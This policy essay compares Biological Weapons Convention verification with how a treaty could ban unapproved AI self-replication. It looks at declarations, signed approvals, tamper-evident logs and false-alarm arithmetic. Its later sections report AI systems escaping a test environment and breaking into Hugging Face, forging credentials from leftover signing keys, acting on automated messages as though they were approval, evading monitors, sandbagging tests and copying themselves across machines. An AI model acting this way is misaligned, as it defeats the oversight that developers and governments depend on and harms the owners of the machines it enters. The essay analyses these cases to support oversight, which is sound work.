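For the most thorough recent study of how the system works, Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 people between May 2023 and January 2024, 38 of whom worked on or with national delegations. Many of them worried about false or missing information, some of it deliberate. Several thought that governments report only what they are happy to share, which rarely includes anything incriminating or unavailable elsewhere. Other errors and gaps had innocent causes, such as mistranslated terms, different ideas of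 what counts as biodefence, and officials who did not know which of their own ministries to ask.

Nobody is responsible for finding these errors, and the Convention has no procedure for checking a return, comparing it with last year's or asking the government about a discrepancy. Shearer and colleagues could not establish how much governments use one another's returns, if at all. An official with several international reports to write has little reason to spend weeks on one that may go unread, and anyone who does read the returns learns less when fewer are filed.

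The rise in numbers is real progress in participation, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the returns. Under a step-by-step approach that Japan has promoted, a government can now begin with a single form, which would presumably count in the total just as a full return does.

### What an unchecked return is good for

The Soviet Union filed returns from 1987, when its secret weapons programme was at full size. After the Convention's members added the form on past programmes, Russia admitted in its 1992 return that an offensive programme had existed, but American and British officials thought the account left a great deal out. The United States also omitted from its returns the biodefence projects that it kept secret during the Protocol talks. Nobody discovered any of these omissions by checking the forms.

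CBW Events describes broad agreement that the returns are not detailed enough for judging compliance. More detail would not solve the main problem, which is that a cheating government chooses what to report. An honest government and a careful dishonest one would both be expected to submit returns that look complete.

Governments file returns partly because the work is useful to them. Officials have to find out which laboratories in their country handle dangerous germs, who is responsible for them and which laws apply. Several delegations told Shearer and colleagues that they had found gaps in their own rules this way, or had met their counterparts in other ministries for the first time. These benefits don't depend on anyone else reading the return, or on other countries being honest. A poorer country can also use its return to show donors where it needs help.

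The interviews probably make them look somewhat larger than they are. Seventeen of the 23 interviews with delegations were with states that file regularly, and eleven states declined to take part. People who have spent years preparing returns are more likely than most to think the returns are worthwhile.

A return also puts a government on record. Iraq's hospital story failed because Iraqi officials had made definite statements that suppliers' sales records could contradict. Similarly, if a return lists three biodefence sites, a defector, journalist or intelligence service that knows of a fourth can point to the omission, and the government will find it harder to maintain an innocent explanation. This works only if the government files a return and someone else has evidence that it is false.

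Under a ban on AI replication, unchecked reports would be most useful for a duty of care, because governments would largely be reporting their own precautions. The reports would provide very little evidence that no copy was running.

### Visits between friends

Some members have gone further and invited foreign experts in. France proposed a peer review scheme in 2011 and held a pilot in Paris in 2013. Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg followed with a joint exercise in 2015, and Germany opened a military microbiology institute in Munich to visitors in 2016. The host chooses the site and the guests, and the visitors cannot demand access.

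Such visits show that a biodefence laboratory can admit foreign visitors without revealing its secrets, which the American government had doubted in 2001. They are little help in judging whether inspections could detect violations, because a host with something to hide would not volunteer the site where it was hidden. CBW Events reports that some members see the visits as a way to try out ideas for a future verification system, and others as a distraction from negotiating one.

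The closest thing to a real test was a voluntary visit that Georgia hosted in 2018. Russia had accused the Lugar Center, a laboratory in Tbilisi built with American money, of secret weapons work. Georgia let a group of foreign experts tour it, and they reported nothing improper. Russia kept making the accusation. A voluntary visit can reassure undecided governments, but an accuser can dismiss it by pointing out that the accused controlled the arrangements.

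### Two accusations against the United States

A member that suspects another of a violation can call a formal consultative meeting of all the members without going to the Security Council. This has happened twice in fifty years, and both times the United States was accused.

Cuba requested the earlier meeting on 30 June 1997. It claimed that an American crop-spraying aircraft had released *Thrips palmi*, an insect that destroys crops, while flying over the island in October 1996. The American government replied that the aircraft was on its way to Colombia to spray drug crops, and that its pilot had let out smoke to make the plane visible to a Cuban airliner nearby. The members met in Geneva from 25 to 27 August under a British chairman, Ian Soutar, and heard both accounts. Governments could then send in written opinions, but no team went to Cuba to examine the infestation. In December, Soutar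 reported that the members could not reach a definitive conclusion, partly because the subject was technically complex and partly because so much time had passed.

Russia called the other meeting in 2022, four months after invading Ukraine. It alleged that Ukrainian laboratories with American military funding were doing weapons work, and its evidence included documents from the laboratories and an American patent for a drone that could release mosquitoes. The United States and Ukraine answered that the laboratories monitored disease and that the funding had made dangerous samples more secure. The members opened the meeting on 26 August, held the main discussion from 5 to 9 September, and reported only that they had not reached consensus.

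Russia then took its complaint to the Security Council, with a draft resolution that would have set up a commission of the Council's fifteen members to investigate. On 2 November 2022, Russia and China voted for the resolution, the United States, Britain and France voted against it, and all ten elected members abstained. A resolution needs nine votes in favour, so this one would have failed even if no country had a veto.

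Few governments found either accusation convincing, but the Convention's procedures did not establish that the accusations were false. Governments mostly believed the countries they had believed beforehand. The United States had no neutral finding to show anyone who still had doubts, although a credible inspectorate could perhaps have provided one in a few weeks. A government wrongly accused of letting an AI system spread from its data centres would be in the same position.

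The American government never used these procedures against the Soviet Union, although it had far better evidence than Cuba or Russia ever produced. The small number of formal complaints doesn't show how often members have suspected one another.

### Investigating an attack

The one way to get independent experts onto the ground lies outside the Convention. Since 1987 the UN Secretary-General has been able to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons when any UN member reports one. The Security Council endorsed the arrangement in 1988. Governments nominate experts and laboratories in advance, and the Secretary-General draws a team from the list. The accused country cannot block an investigation from starting.

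A government can still keep inspectors out, since nobody can compel it to admit them. When Syria reported a chemical attack in March 2013, it argued with the UN over access for months, and the inspectors did not reach Damascus until August. A much larger attack took place while they were there. They collected samples within days and confirmed that someone had used sarin, a nerve agent. The case shows that an investigation can produce a clear finding if inspectors reach the site quickly.

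No Secretary-General has yet used the power for a biological attack, which would be harder to investigate because an outbreak can look natural for weeks. The power also covers only *use*, so it would not have applied to Al Hakam or the Soviet institutes, where people were making weapons that nobody had used. This is a large gap for biological weapons, but it would be smaller for a conduct ban on replication, because the forbidden act is itself an event that investigators could try to reconstruct.

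### Verification returns to the agenda

In December 2022 the members set up a Working Group to strengthen the Convention, with verification as one of its subjects. Dando and Whitby attribute the change to the United States, which told the conference it was willing to explore "possible verification measures". The Arms Control Association (2024) adds another cause, Russia's accusations about Ukraine, which had just shown how little the existing procedures could settle.

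The Working Group had sixty days of negotiating time over four years to cover seven subjects, including the returns, scientific advice and help for poorer countries, and it works by consensus. In February 2026, CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reported clear agreement on one point about verification, that the next review conference, in 2027, should create another working group to discuss it.

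Members have struggled even to agree on what those future talks should cover. The United States wanted to focus on the Convention's first two articles, which forbid biological weapons and require members to destroy any they have. Many other delegations wanted a wider scope, and some also wanted to verify the promise of peaceful scientific exchange, which would mean examining rich countries' export controls. Members also disagree about whether verification rules should be legally binding. Some argue that no verification system can work unless all of it is binding, while others would combine binding rules with voluntary ones. CBW Events describes both disputes as long-standing.

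Negotiations sped up in August. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) records that delegates agreed on the whole section about the annual returns and nearly all of the text about what verification talks might cover. By the end of the month, they had accepted 93.5% of the draft report at least informally, up from about 75% in February.

That percentage measures how much of the text is agreed, and the short passages left over are the difficult ones. The chairman, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, had set several topics aside so that negotiations on the rest could progress: trade sanctions, the role of consensus, and how much the annual meetings may decide. *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the American security organisation NTI, singles out export controls as deeply contested, as they were in 2001. All the agreed paragraphs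 are provisional, so if the report as a whole fails, no government has to stand by any of them. CBW Events names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that have raised objections in recent sessions, but the United States has also resisted points that everyone else accepted.

The last session opened on 7 December 2026, with five days to finish. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, reminded delegates in a video message that the Convention still has no way to verify compliance, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026). Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, had warned in August that without an agreement the process "risks imploding". If the session succeeds, the members will have agreed, after four years, to discuss verification, which is more progress than they made in the previous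 twenty years.

### An AI system to verify the Convention

In a speech to the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, President Trump said the United States would lead an international effort to enforce the Convention by building an AI verification system "that everyone can trust". He did not explain what the system would examine, who would run it or what would happen if it detected a possible violation.

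Little has followed in Geneva. In the two 2026 sessions before December, the American delegation argued for a narrower scope and raised questions about binding measures. In its daily accounts, CBW Events mentions no American design for an AI system and no discussion of one.

Nobody currently analyses the returns. An AI system could read all of them, in every language, and compare them with earlier returns, scientific papers and company records. It might well detect that a laboratory had vanished from a list or that a biodefence programme had published nothing for five years. A human would then have to ask the government about it, and the Convention gives nobody the authority to insist on an answer. Russia, which did not accept the foreign experts' verdict on the laboratory in Tbilisi, would probably not trust an American model's findings either.

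Such a system would also depend on the records it received, and the Convention's forms don't cover purchases of growth medium, the evidence that forced Iraq to admit it had a biological weapons program.

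## Can forbidden replication be told apart from ordinary copying?

Data centres routinely copy AI models, so finding a copy does not by itself prove a violation. Under a conduct ban, the copy is illegal only if nobody approved it, and nothing in the weights or the running program shows whether anybody did. Inspectors faced a similar problem at Al Hakam, Iraq's biological weapons plant, where the fermenters would have looked much the same if the plant had really made animal feed.

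### Lawful events that resemble replication

The table compares what someone without access to a company's records could see of each event with what would turn it into a violation.

| Lawful event | What an outsider could observe | What would make it unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud service starts extra copies when demand rises | More chips at work and more traffic, mostly inside one company's network | An AI system started the copies, or changed the rule for starting them, without permission |
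| A company backs up its weights | A large file moving to a storage site | An AI system loads the file and runs it there without approval |
| An agent launches other agents to share its work | A burst of requests to the model's usual servers | The agent installs the model on hardware that nobody assigned to the job |
| A customer installs an open-weight model | A download from a public site, then inference on the customer's machine | An AI system did the installing and nobody had asked it to |
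| A laboratory tests whether a model can replicate | A model breaking into machines and installing itself | The owner of a machine did not consent, or the copying went beyond the test |

Backups are the easiest to distinguish from forbidden replication, because a stored file is not a working copy until someone loads it. Extra copies that handle heavy demand are nearly as easy, because ordinary scheduling software starts them under a rule that an engineer wrote, and the AI system has no part in the decision.

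Agents that launch other agents are harder to classify. Usually no weights move, since each new agent is just another conversation with a model that is already running. But an agent that starts a thousand conversations can indirectly cause the scheduling software to start another copy of the model. A treaty could reasonably exempt such copies if a human had set the scheduling rule and a limit, although an agent could abuse the exemption by triggering the rule on purpose.

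Instructions can also be vague. Suppose an engineer tells a coding agent to get a model running on a new server, and the agent, which runs on open weights, installs a copy of those weights. The engineer approved installing a model but never thought about which one. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether the engineer approved this copy, and nobody outside the company would know the instruction was ambiguous.

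Outsiders may see even less than the table suggests. In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a security test got out of their environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. According to Techzine's *OpenAI test leads to incident at Hugging Face*, Hugging Face first described an attack by an "external AI agent", and the two companies traced it to OpenAI's test only after a joint investigation. Although this was a break-in and not a replication, Hugging Face had full access to its own machines and still could not tell whose agent it was, let alone what anyone had approved.

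### Whose approval counts?

Read literally, a ban on replication "without human approval" would cover a model that acted on its own but not one that a criminal ordered to spread across strangers' computers, because the criminal would have approved every copy. The treaty would therefore have to specify whose approval counts, and the obvious answer is someone with authority over both the model and the machine that receives it.

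The Convention's general purpose criterion offers another way to close the gap. Applied to AI, it would make a copy unlawful if nobody could justify its purpose, the number of copies or where they run. It would be easy to justify forty copies of a customer-service model on rented servers in a busy week, but not forty copies on other people's home routers. Unlike a test of human intent, this test would catch a copy that nobody ordered, provided the treaty also made some person or company answerable for it.

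In biology, arguments over how to tell offensive research from defensive research usually end in a dispute about intent. *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research* describes a 1970 study which concluded that one could perhaps tell them apart, but largely by what one already knew or suspected about the country doing the research. Its author later called this circular. In 1984 the lawyer Richard Falk complained that only intent separated the two kinds of research, which invited abuse. A Pentagon official replied that a better definition would be "extremely difficult - if not impossible" to develop.

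Approval is easier to look for than intent because a particular person gives it before the copy starts, and it can leave a record. Bijl, Cürük and Ding (2025), in *The INTENT Framework*, consider hostile intent in biology practically impossible to prove, so they would judge laboratories on things visitors can observe, such as management oversight, paperwork and willingness to accept audits. Poor paperwork would count against a laboratory whether or not anyone there meant harm.

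A replication ban could go further and make the missing record itself the violation. Any running copy for which nobody could produce an approval would be unlawful, and inspectors would not have to work out what anyone had been thinking. (It should not borrow the scoring, though. Bijl and colleagues average four indicators on a scale from 1 to 4, so a laboratory with perfect marks on three of them that refused all outside scrutiny would score 1.75, close to the best tier.)

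### What a signed approval proves

A digital signature is a number computed from a message and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that message. A company could set up its machines to start a copy only with a signed approval naming the model, the machine, the time limit and the person responsible.

The company would also log each start. Every log entry would include a short mathematical fingerprint of the one before, so if an old entry were changed, it would no longer match the fingerprint in the next. If the company regularly gave the newest fingerprint to an outside body, it could not rewrite the log later without being detectable. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, an account of a closed discussion among 76 experts in December 2025, recommends the related measures of tamper-proof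 commitments by developers and compulsory logging by companies that supply compute.

If a responsible person is named, inspectors can interview them and a court can punish them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective for checking many kinds of claims about AI.

All this would probably work well for honest companies. The most common failure would be blanket approval. An engineer who has to sign for every copy will soon sign a rule that permits any number of copies for a year, and after that nobody can learn anything about a particular copy from the signature.

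Agents don't reliably wait for an answer either. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes simulated hacking exercises in which the AI Security Institute tested the model. Astra often (81%) tried to ask the user's permission for certain actions, but sometimes (27%) it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, it recognised in its written reasoning that the messages were automated. A log of the exchange would contain a request followed by a reply, which a reader could easily mistake for approval.

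A full record doesn't always settle whether an action was authorized. In another test in the system card, an AI monitor had to judge whether a model had obtained consent before acting. The monitor and the grader sometimes disagreed about which file operation had needed consent. In long records, the monitor also had trouble telling whether approval had come before or after the code ran. A treaty body would face the same disputes between governments.

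Records can also be forged. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that in one OpenAI test run, a model found signing-key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to create a new administrator credential. An approval signed with a stolen key passes every mathematical check. Companies can make theft much harder by keeping the key on a separate device that works only when someone presses a button, but an agent might still persuade a person to press it.

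The hardest case is a state that secretly approves replication. Its security service could order a system to spread through a rival's networks and keep the valid approval secret. A ban that required only human approval would allow this. Requiring consent from the owner of each receiving machine would make it illegal, but the state would still control the records. Participants in the discussion reported by The Future Society expected governments and companies to cite national security and claim that superficial human oversight was enough.

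### A thousand false alarms

Suppose, for illustration, that the world's data centres start a million copies a day and that one of them is unlawful. If every copy is tested, and the test always catches the unlawful one but wrongly flags 0.1% of the lawful ones, it will raise about 1,000 false alarms a day and one true one. If each alarm took an hour to clear, the work would keep 125 people busy full time, and any alarm could become an accusation against a government.

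The share of alarms that are true is *du* / (*du* + *fN*), where *d* is the chance of catching an unlawful copy, *u* the number of unlawful copies, *f* the false-alarm rate and *N* the number of lawful copies. In the example, *d* is already 1, so a more sensitive test would not help. For half the alarms to be true, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from one in a thousand to one in a million.

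Reducing *N* is easier. Suppose automatic checks could clear every copy that a registered scheduler had started, on a registered machine, with a valid signature, leaving perhaps 1,000 unexplained copies a day. The same test would then raise about one false alarm a day, and any given alarm would have an even chance of being true. But this works only if the unlawful copy is among the 1,000. If an agent had used a stolen key, its copy would be among the 999,000 that the checks cleared.

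An alarm is also more likely to be true if the system keeps spreading. With a hundred unlawful copies a day, about 9% of alarms would be true, and the true ones would probably cluster around the same file or a chain of connected machines. The test is therefore much better at detecting an outbreak than a single copy. An outbreak is also more likely to matter, but it is harder to stop.

OpenAI ran an experiment fairly close to this problem. It rebuilt some of its internal services in isolation and told Astra to do an ordinary coding job while secretly doing something forbidden, such as transferring protected weights or starting an unapproved version of a model. Astra almost never got past a monitor that saw everything it did. However, OpenAI had tuned this monitor to miss as little as possible, with "little concern for low precision", so false alarms hardly counted against it.

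Astra sometimes avoided triggering the top-priority alert in OpenAI's everyday monitoring system, which determines when to page the security team. In one run, given step-by-step instructions, it moved a model's work to an unmonitored server and described the change as a permitted test. A specialised monitor with the full record, except for the secret instruction, let it pass.

For closed models, a copy's location may be a better guide to whether it is forbidden than whether someone approved it. Scher and Thiergart suggest using strong security to keep weights inside a data centre and monitoring the site closely. If a developer allows no copies outside three named buildings, a copy anywhere else has been stolen or has escaped, and inspectors don't need to check whether it was approved. This method doesn't work for open-weight models, which anyone may legally run almost anywhere.

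### The American biodefence projects

On 4 September 2001, six weeks after the United States rejected the Protocol, the *New York Times* revealed three secret American projects that studied biological weapons by making parts of them. *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control* (Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau, 2002) describes all three. In Project Clear Vision, the CIA built and tested a copy of a Soviet bomblet for spraying germs. In Project Bacchus, a Pentagon agency assembled a small germ factory in the Nevada desert from commercial parts. Project Jefferson included a plan to recreate a strain of anthrax that Russian scientists had first made and that might resist the American vaccine.

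Bacchus was partly a test of whether buying the equipment would leave a recognisable pattern. The participants hoped it would, but they found none. Iraq's enormous purchases of growth medium had exposed its biological weapons programme, but Bacchus cost only $1.6 million. It still produced two pounds of a harmless anthrax substitute, in particles small enough to inhale, according to Enemark's *United States biodefense, international law, and the problem of intent*.

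At the U.S. Department of Defense's *News Briefing* (2001) that day, the spokesperson Victoria Clarke called all the work "consistent with U.S. treaty obligations". Government lawyers had disagreed about Clear Vision. Some defended it because its purpose was defensive, and officials pointed out that the bomblet had no fuse. Others thought it was a bomb regardless of what its builders meant to do with it.

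Enemark thinks the text of the Convention supports the critics of Clear Vision. Article I allows germs that have a peaceful justification, but its clause on delivery equipment bans anything "designed" for hostile use. What an object was designed for doesn't depend on how someone uses it. A person can stir paint with a rifle, but its makers designed it to fire bullets. James Leonard, who led the American delegation that negotiated the treaty, agreed that it was never meant to allow such devices for defence. This reading is persuasive for a bomblet but weaker for a factory made of ordinary commercial equipment. Enemark considers Bacchus questionable and Jefferson the closest to lawful, since Jefferson involved a known strain and a gram or less of material.

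Lists of warning signs would not have settled the dispute. Zanders and colleagues list activities that analysts widely treat as possible signs of an offensive programme, including work on new disease strains, delivery systems and production plants. The American projects involved all of these. An inspector who relied on the list would have suspected a weapons programme, and one who accepted the American explanation would have found it hard to reject the same explanation from Iran or Russia. In Brugger's *International Reaction to Secret U.S. Bio-Weapons Research Muted*, a European official says that others could now more easily pass off their own work as biodefence.

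Legitimate research on AI replication can also look like a violation. When Palisade Research had a model copy itself across four countries, an outsider would have seen an AI system breaking into one machine after another. The experiment was legitimate because the researchers had rented the machines, and they later published what they had done. A ban with no research exemption would stop the experiments that show governments how close the danger is, but a broad exemption would let any violator claim to be doing research.

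The experience of 2001 suggests that the exemption should require notice. Enemark reports that non-governmental organisations proposed disclosing the types and locations of biodefence work while allowing its results to stay confidential. An AI laboratory could likewise tell the treaty body in advance which model it would test, on which machines and with how many copies, while keeping its methods confidential.

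Any copy outside those limits would then be a violation, even if it was an accident. Such accidents could happen. OpenAI acknowledges that during an internal test, the models in the Hugging Face incident got around controls meant to isolate them from the internet. If they had copied themselves outside the limits, that would have been a violation whether or not the research was defensive.

### Testing the ability instead

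A capability ban avoids many of these problems, because nobody has to sort through a million copies or trace an approval. But while a successful test shows that a model can replicate under those conditions, a failed one may only mean that the testers didn't try hard enough. A government that tests its own companies' models has a reason not to try hard. RepliBench allowed each model ten attempts at a task, and a tester who allowed only one would have reported lower scores.

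The wording of a test's instructions can greatly change its results. In the AI Security Institute's hacking exercises, Astra attacked targets outside the permitted scope in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether internet access was allowed, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled out access more explicitly. A tester could honestly report either 12% or 0.4% for the same model, though both figures measure what the model did, not what it was able to do.

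Models can also often tell that they are in a test. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 746 records, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. They scored each model by how often it would rate a random test record as more test-like than a random real one. Guessing would score 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each closed-model company did best. Questions that worked well on one model could do little better than chance on another, so the results depended on the tester's choice of questions.

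A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. So a high score for test awareness doesn't show that a test result is wrong.

Evaluators are reluctant to vouch for a test result when the model often mentions being tested. Apollo Research, an outside firm that tested Astra for deception and sabotage, found that the model did so in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 50.6% at the maximum. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it had seen were not substantial evidence either way. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model because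 the model had mentioned being tested so often.

Deliberate underperformance is the more direct threat to a capability ban. OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of them for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI concludes that it probably could not reliably catch covert underperformance. Astra did this because it was told to, which makes the result less worrying for a company testing its own model than for a treaty partner. A government that wanted to hide an ability could give the same instruction or train the model to follow it.

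Testers with access to a model's internal workings could do better. *A Calibrated Instrument* also cites Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently in tests and then adjusted its internal activity until it behaved as it did with real users. But this requires the weights, which companies are least willing to share. Scher and Thiergart propose running tests on secure hardware that accepts only code both sides have approved and could also confirm that the model under test is the one in use, though they doubt that existing chips would withstand an attack by a determined state.

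A conduct ban requires a much harder search than a capability ban, but the search yields firmer evidence. An unapproved copy on someone else's machine is a violation regardless of how well anyone tested the model. A capability ban would also be violated from its first day, because no government can recall every downloaded copy of the Qwen models that have already replicated in tests.

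## What would states and companies have to declare?

A declaration is a party's formal report of its relevant sites, equipment or activities, which others can check. Requiring declarations makes some violations much easier to prove. Suppose inspectors find an undeclared warehouse with 5,000 AI chips running in it. If the owner had a duty to declare it, the failure to do so is a violation, whatever the chips were doing. Without that duty, the inspectors would have to show that the chips were running a forbidden copy, which the owner could delete before they got to it.

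Declarations also give analysts statements to compare with other evidence, as Iraq's claims about its hospitals did. The Biological Weapons Convention's annual returns rarely help in this way.

A treaty also needs a *declaration trigger*, the criterion for what a party must report. Setting it too high leaves out the dangerous cases, while setting it too low produces more reports than anyone will read.

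### Tonnes of chemicals and vials of bacteria

Declarations work best in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists. A country may hold no more than one tonne in total of chemicals on the strictest list, such as sarin and mustard gas, and only for purposes such as medical research or testing protective equipment. Thiodiglycol, which chemists can turn into mustard gas, is on the middle list because manufacturers also use it in inks and dyes. A plant must declare it above one tonne a year and is open to routine inspection above ten tonnes. For phosgene, which was used as a weapon in the First World War and is now used to make plastics, the thresholds are 30 and 200 tonnes.

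These thresholds make sense because chemical warfare takes tonnes of material. A government gains little by keeping one plant below the threshold, and if it spreads production over many plants, it has to hide them all. Inspectors can also compare what a plant bought with what it sold.

No such number works for bacteria, because a laboratory can grow a dangerous quantity from one vial within days of its declaration.

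AI resembles both cases. Chips don't multiply, so a government can count them as it counts tonnes of chemicals. Model weights are like bacteria, because anyone with one file can make a thousand copies.

Counting chips still limits how many copies a site could be running. An H100 can hold two copies of a 27-billion-weight model at one byte per weight, with some memory to spare, so a site with 10,000 of them can run about 20,000 copies at once. The declaration would rule out a million copies, but it would not show whether the site was running no forbidden copies or 20,000.

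### Chips and data centres

Data centre owners would file this part of the declaration, and each government would total the figures for its territory. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips.

Analysts could check the totals with simple arithmetic. Last year's chips, plus purchases, minus exports and scrapped chips, should equal this year's chips. This is the method that exposed Iraq's growth medium, and it should work better for AI because there are so few chipmakers to ask. (Confirming on site that the declared chips are there is a separate job.)

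A cheat would probably start by overreporting how many chips have been scrapped. If 1% of a country's 200,000 chips fail in a year and its government reports 3%, it can move 4,000 working chips elsewhere and its declared totals will still add up. Requiring owners to hand over dead chips would close most of that loophole. Owners could also split a large cluster into groups of fifteen in separate buildings, or rent chips through several companies so that no single customer looks large.

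The more serious weakness is that a threshold of 16 chips would miss the systems that have actually copied themselves. Qwen3.6-27B, the open-weight model that copied itself across four countries, needs only one data-centre chip at each location. Lowering the threshold to one chip would cover many universities and small firms but still exclude gaming computers. A replicator running on household computers, as Zhou and Freeman expect, would have "no centralized point to shut off", and the owners of those computers would not think of them as AI equipment.

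### Models above a threshold

Developers could instead declare their models, and a few laws already require this. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act uses a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>.

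Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token of text. Alibaba said it trained its earlier Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens. If it used as many for Qwen3.6-27B, the training took about 6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion, or 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. That is a little over half the European threshold and about a seventeenth of the Californian one, so this model could copy itself from machine to machine without Alibaba ever having been required to declare it. Alibaba would have had to declare it under the threshold of 10<sup>24</sup> in the draft by Scher and colleagues, but a declaration made now would not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

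Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that outsiders can verify and audit limits on how companies develop and release frontier AI. They may well be right about the largest models, which leave evidence because they take months of work on thousands of chips. Small models leave much less, and a company can keep a model below the threshold for declaration by training it on a larger model's output.

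A capability trigger avoids this problem in principle, because a developer would have to declare any model able to replicate, however small. But judging whether a model has reached the threshold has been difficult, even for companies assessing their own systems. In February, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that a model had reached its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

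By November, Anthropic had issued two documents, a day apart, that reached different conclusions about the threshold. In its report on Claude Mythos 5.2, it said that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". In its filing to American financial regulators, it said that the company had met it, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both can be true, since one document is about a model and the other about the company. A treaty would have to specify whether the finding about the model or the one about the company triggers a declaration, or a government could choose whichever answer it preferred.

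A declaration that a model can't replicate would be weak evidence, because a model that fails replication tests may still be able to replicate. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets the new laws, treats the result of a single round of tests as a lower bound on what a model can do.

Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, would be harder to dispute. OpenAI called for shared industry standards in *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026). *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted summary, reports that the company would use perplexity alongside other tests to decide when a model reaches a threshold. Perplexity tracks general ability fairly well, but a limit set for the strongest models would again miss the small ones that can already copy themselves.

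### Do Anthropic and OpenAI still have a replication threshold?

Neither company does. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four thresholds: help with known chemical or biological weapons, help with new ones, AI systems that could sabotage important work, and automated research. In October 2024, Anthropic turned its replication threshold into a "checkpoint" that would prompt more testing but not automatically require stronger safeguards, saying that the abilities it originally had in mind would not justify them. The current list has no replication checkpoint either.

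OpenAI reached a similar position in April 2025, when its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* put "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" among its Research Categories, for risks that the company studied but that didn't yet meet its criteria for formal tracking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the five criteria require a danger to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. The article describes the Research Categories as areas where understanding is limited or the tests are not good enough. The same month, the AI Security Institute published RepliBench, its set of replication tests.

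In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that a company can't safely defend only against threats it can describe in detail, and he thought this was especially true of replication. His objection is a good one for safety planning but less useful for a treaty, which has to describe what people must report.

This position could change. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI announced a new version of the framework in August. Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI was still judging its models by the old version. It found that Astra could discover and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, so the company already measures an important part of replication under the heading of cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also describes something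 close to replication. Its top tier for loss of control gives as an example a model that can "acquire resources and expand capacity against active countermeasures", but OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except for those concerning self-improvement.

A company can't declare an ability it hasn't tested for. If governments wanted companies to declare any model that can replicate autonomously, they would need to prescribe the test, and probably have a public institute run it. Otherwise a developer that hadn't tested its models could truthfully report no such models.

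### Experiments and copies of the weights

Another kind of declaration would be advance notice of replication experiments. Notice might be required for any test in which a model can access both a set of weights and a second machine. Universities, small research groups and AI companies would all have to give notice, and one notice could cover a series of runs.

Honest laboratories would have little reason to object to the declaration, but it would miss hobbyists and anyone who triggered replication by accident. A state could also describe a replication test as ordinary security testing. A laboratory that declared every test it ran, most of them irrelevant, would make the important one nearly as hard to find.

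Declarations could also cover who holds a model's weights. For a closed model, this would be the most useful declaration, because inspectors would learn from it where copies are allowed to be. Developers and the cloud companies that host their models would file it. The list would have to stay confidential, because thieves could use it to find the weights.

Such a list would be unworkable for open-weight models because anyone can download them. Zhou and Freeman note that an AI worm could download its weights again from a public site onto each new machine, so it would not even have to carry them. The sites could declare their download records, which might reveal an unusual burst, but those records would miss copies that people share privately.

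A cheat could also disguise a closed model. The fingerprint that identifies a file changes completely if a single weight changes, so a few minutes of further training would produce a model that behaves almost identically but matches nothing on the list. Inspectors would have to compare the models' weights or answers, which takes much longer.

### When a copy gets out

Incident reports suit a conduct ban best, because the incident is itself the forbidden event. Besides the developer, cloud companies and the owners of machines that receive copies of the AI could also report. A developer that expected them to do so would have less reason to stay silent.

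Two laws in force in 2026 require similar reports. The preamble to the EU's AI Act mentions the risk of models "making copies of themselves". Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, developers report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office, within five days if model weights have been exfiltrated, including by the model itself. California requires developers above its training threshold to report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

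The definitions leave out a good deal, possibly including a copy that spreads quietly across strangers' servers. In California, the theft or escape of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or is injured. A model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's framework follows the Californian definition of catastrophe, which is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

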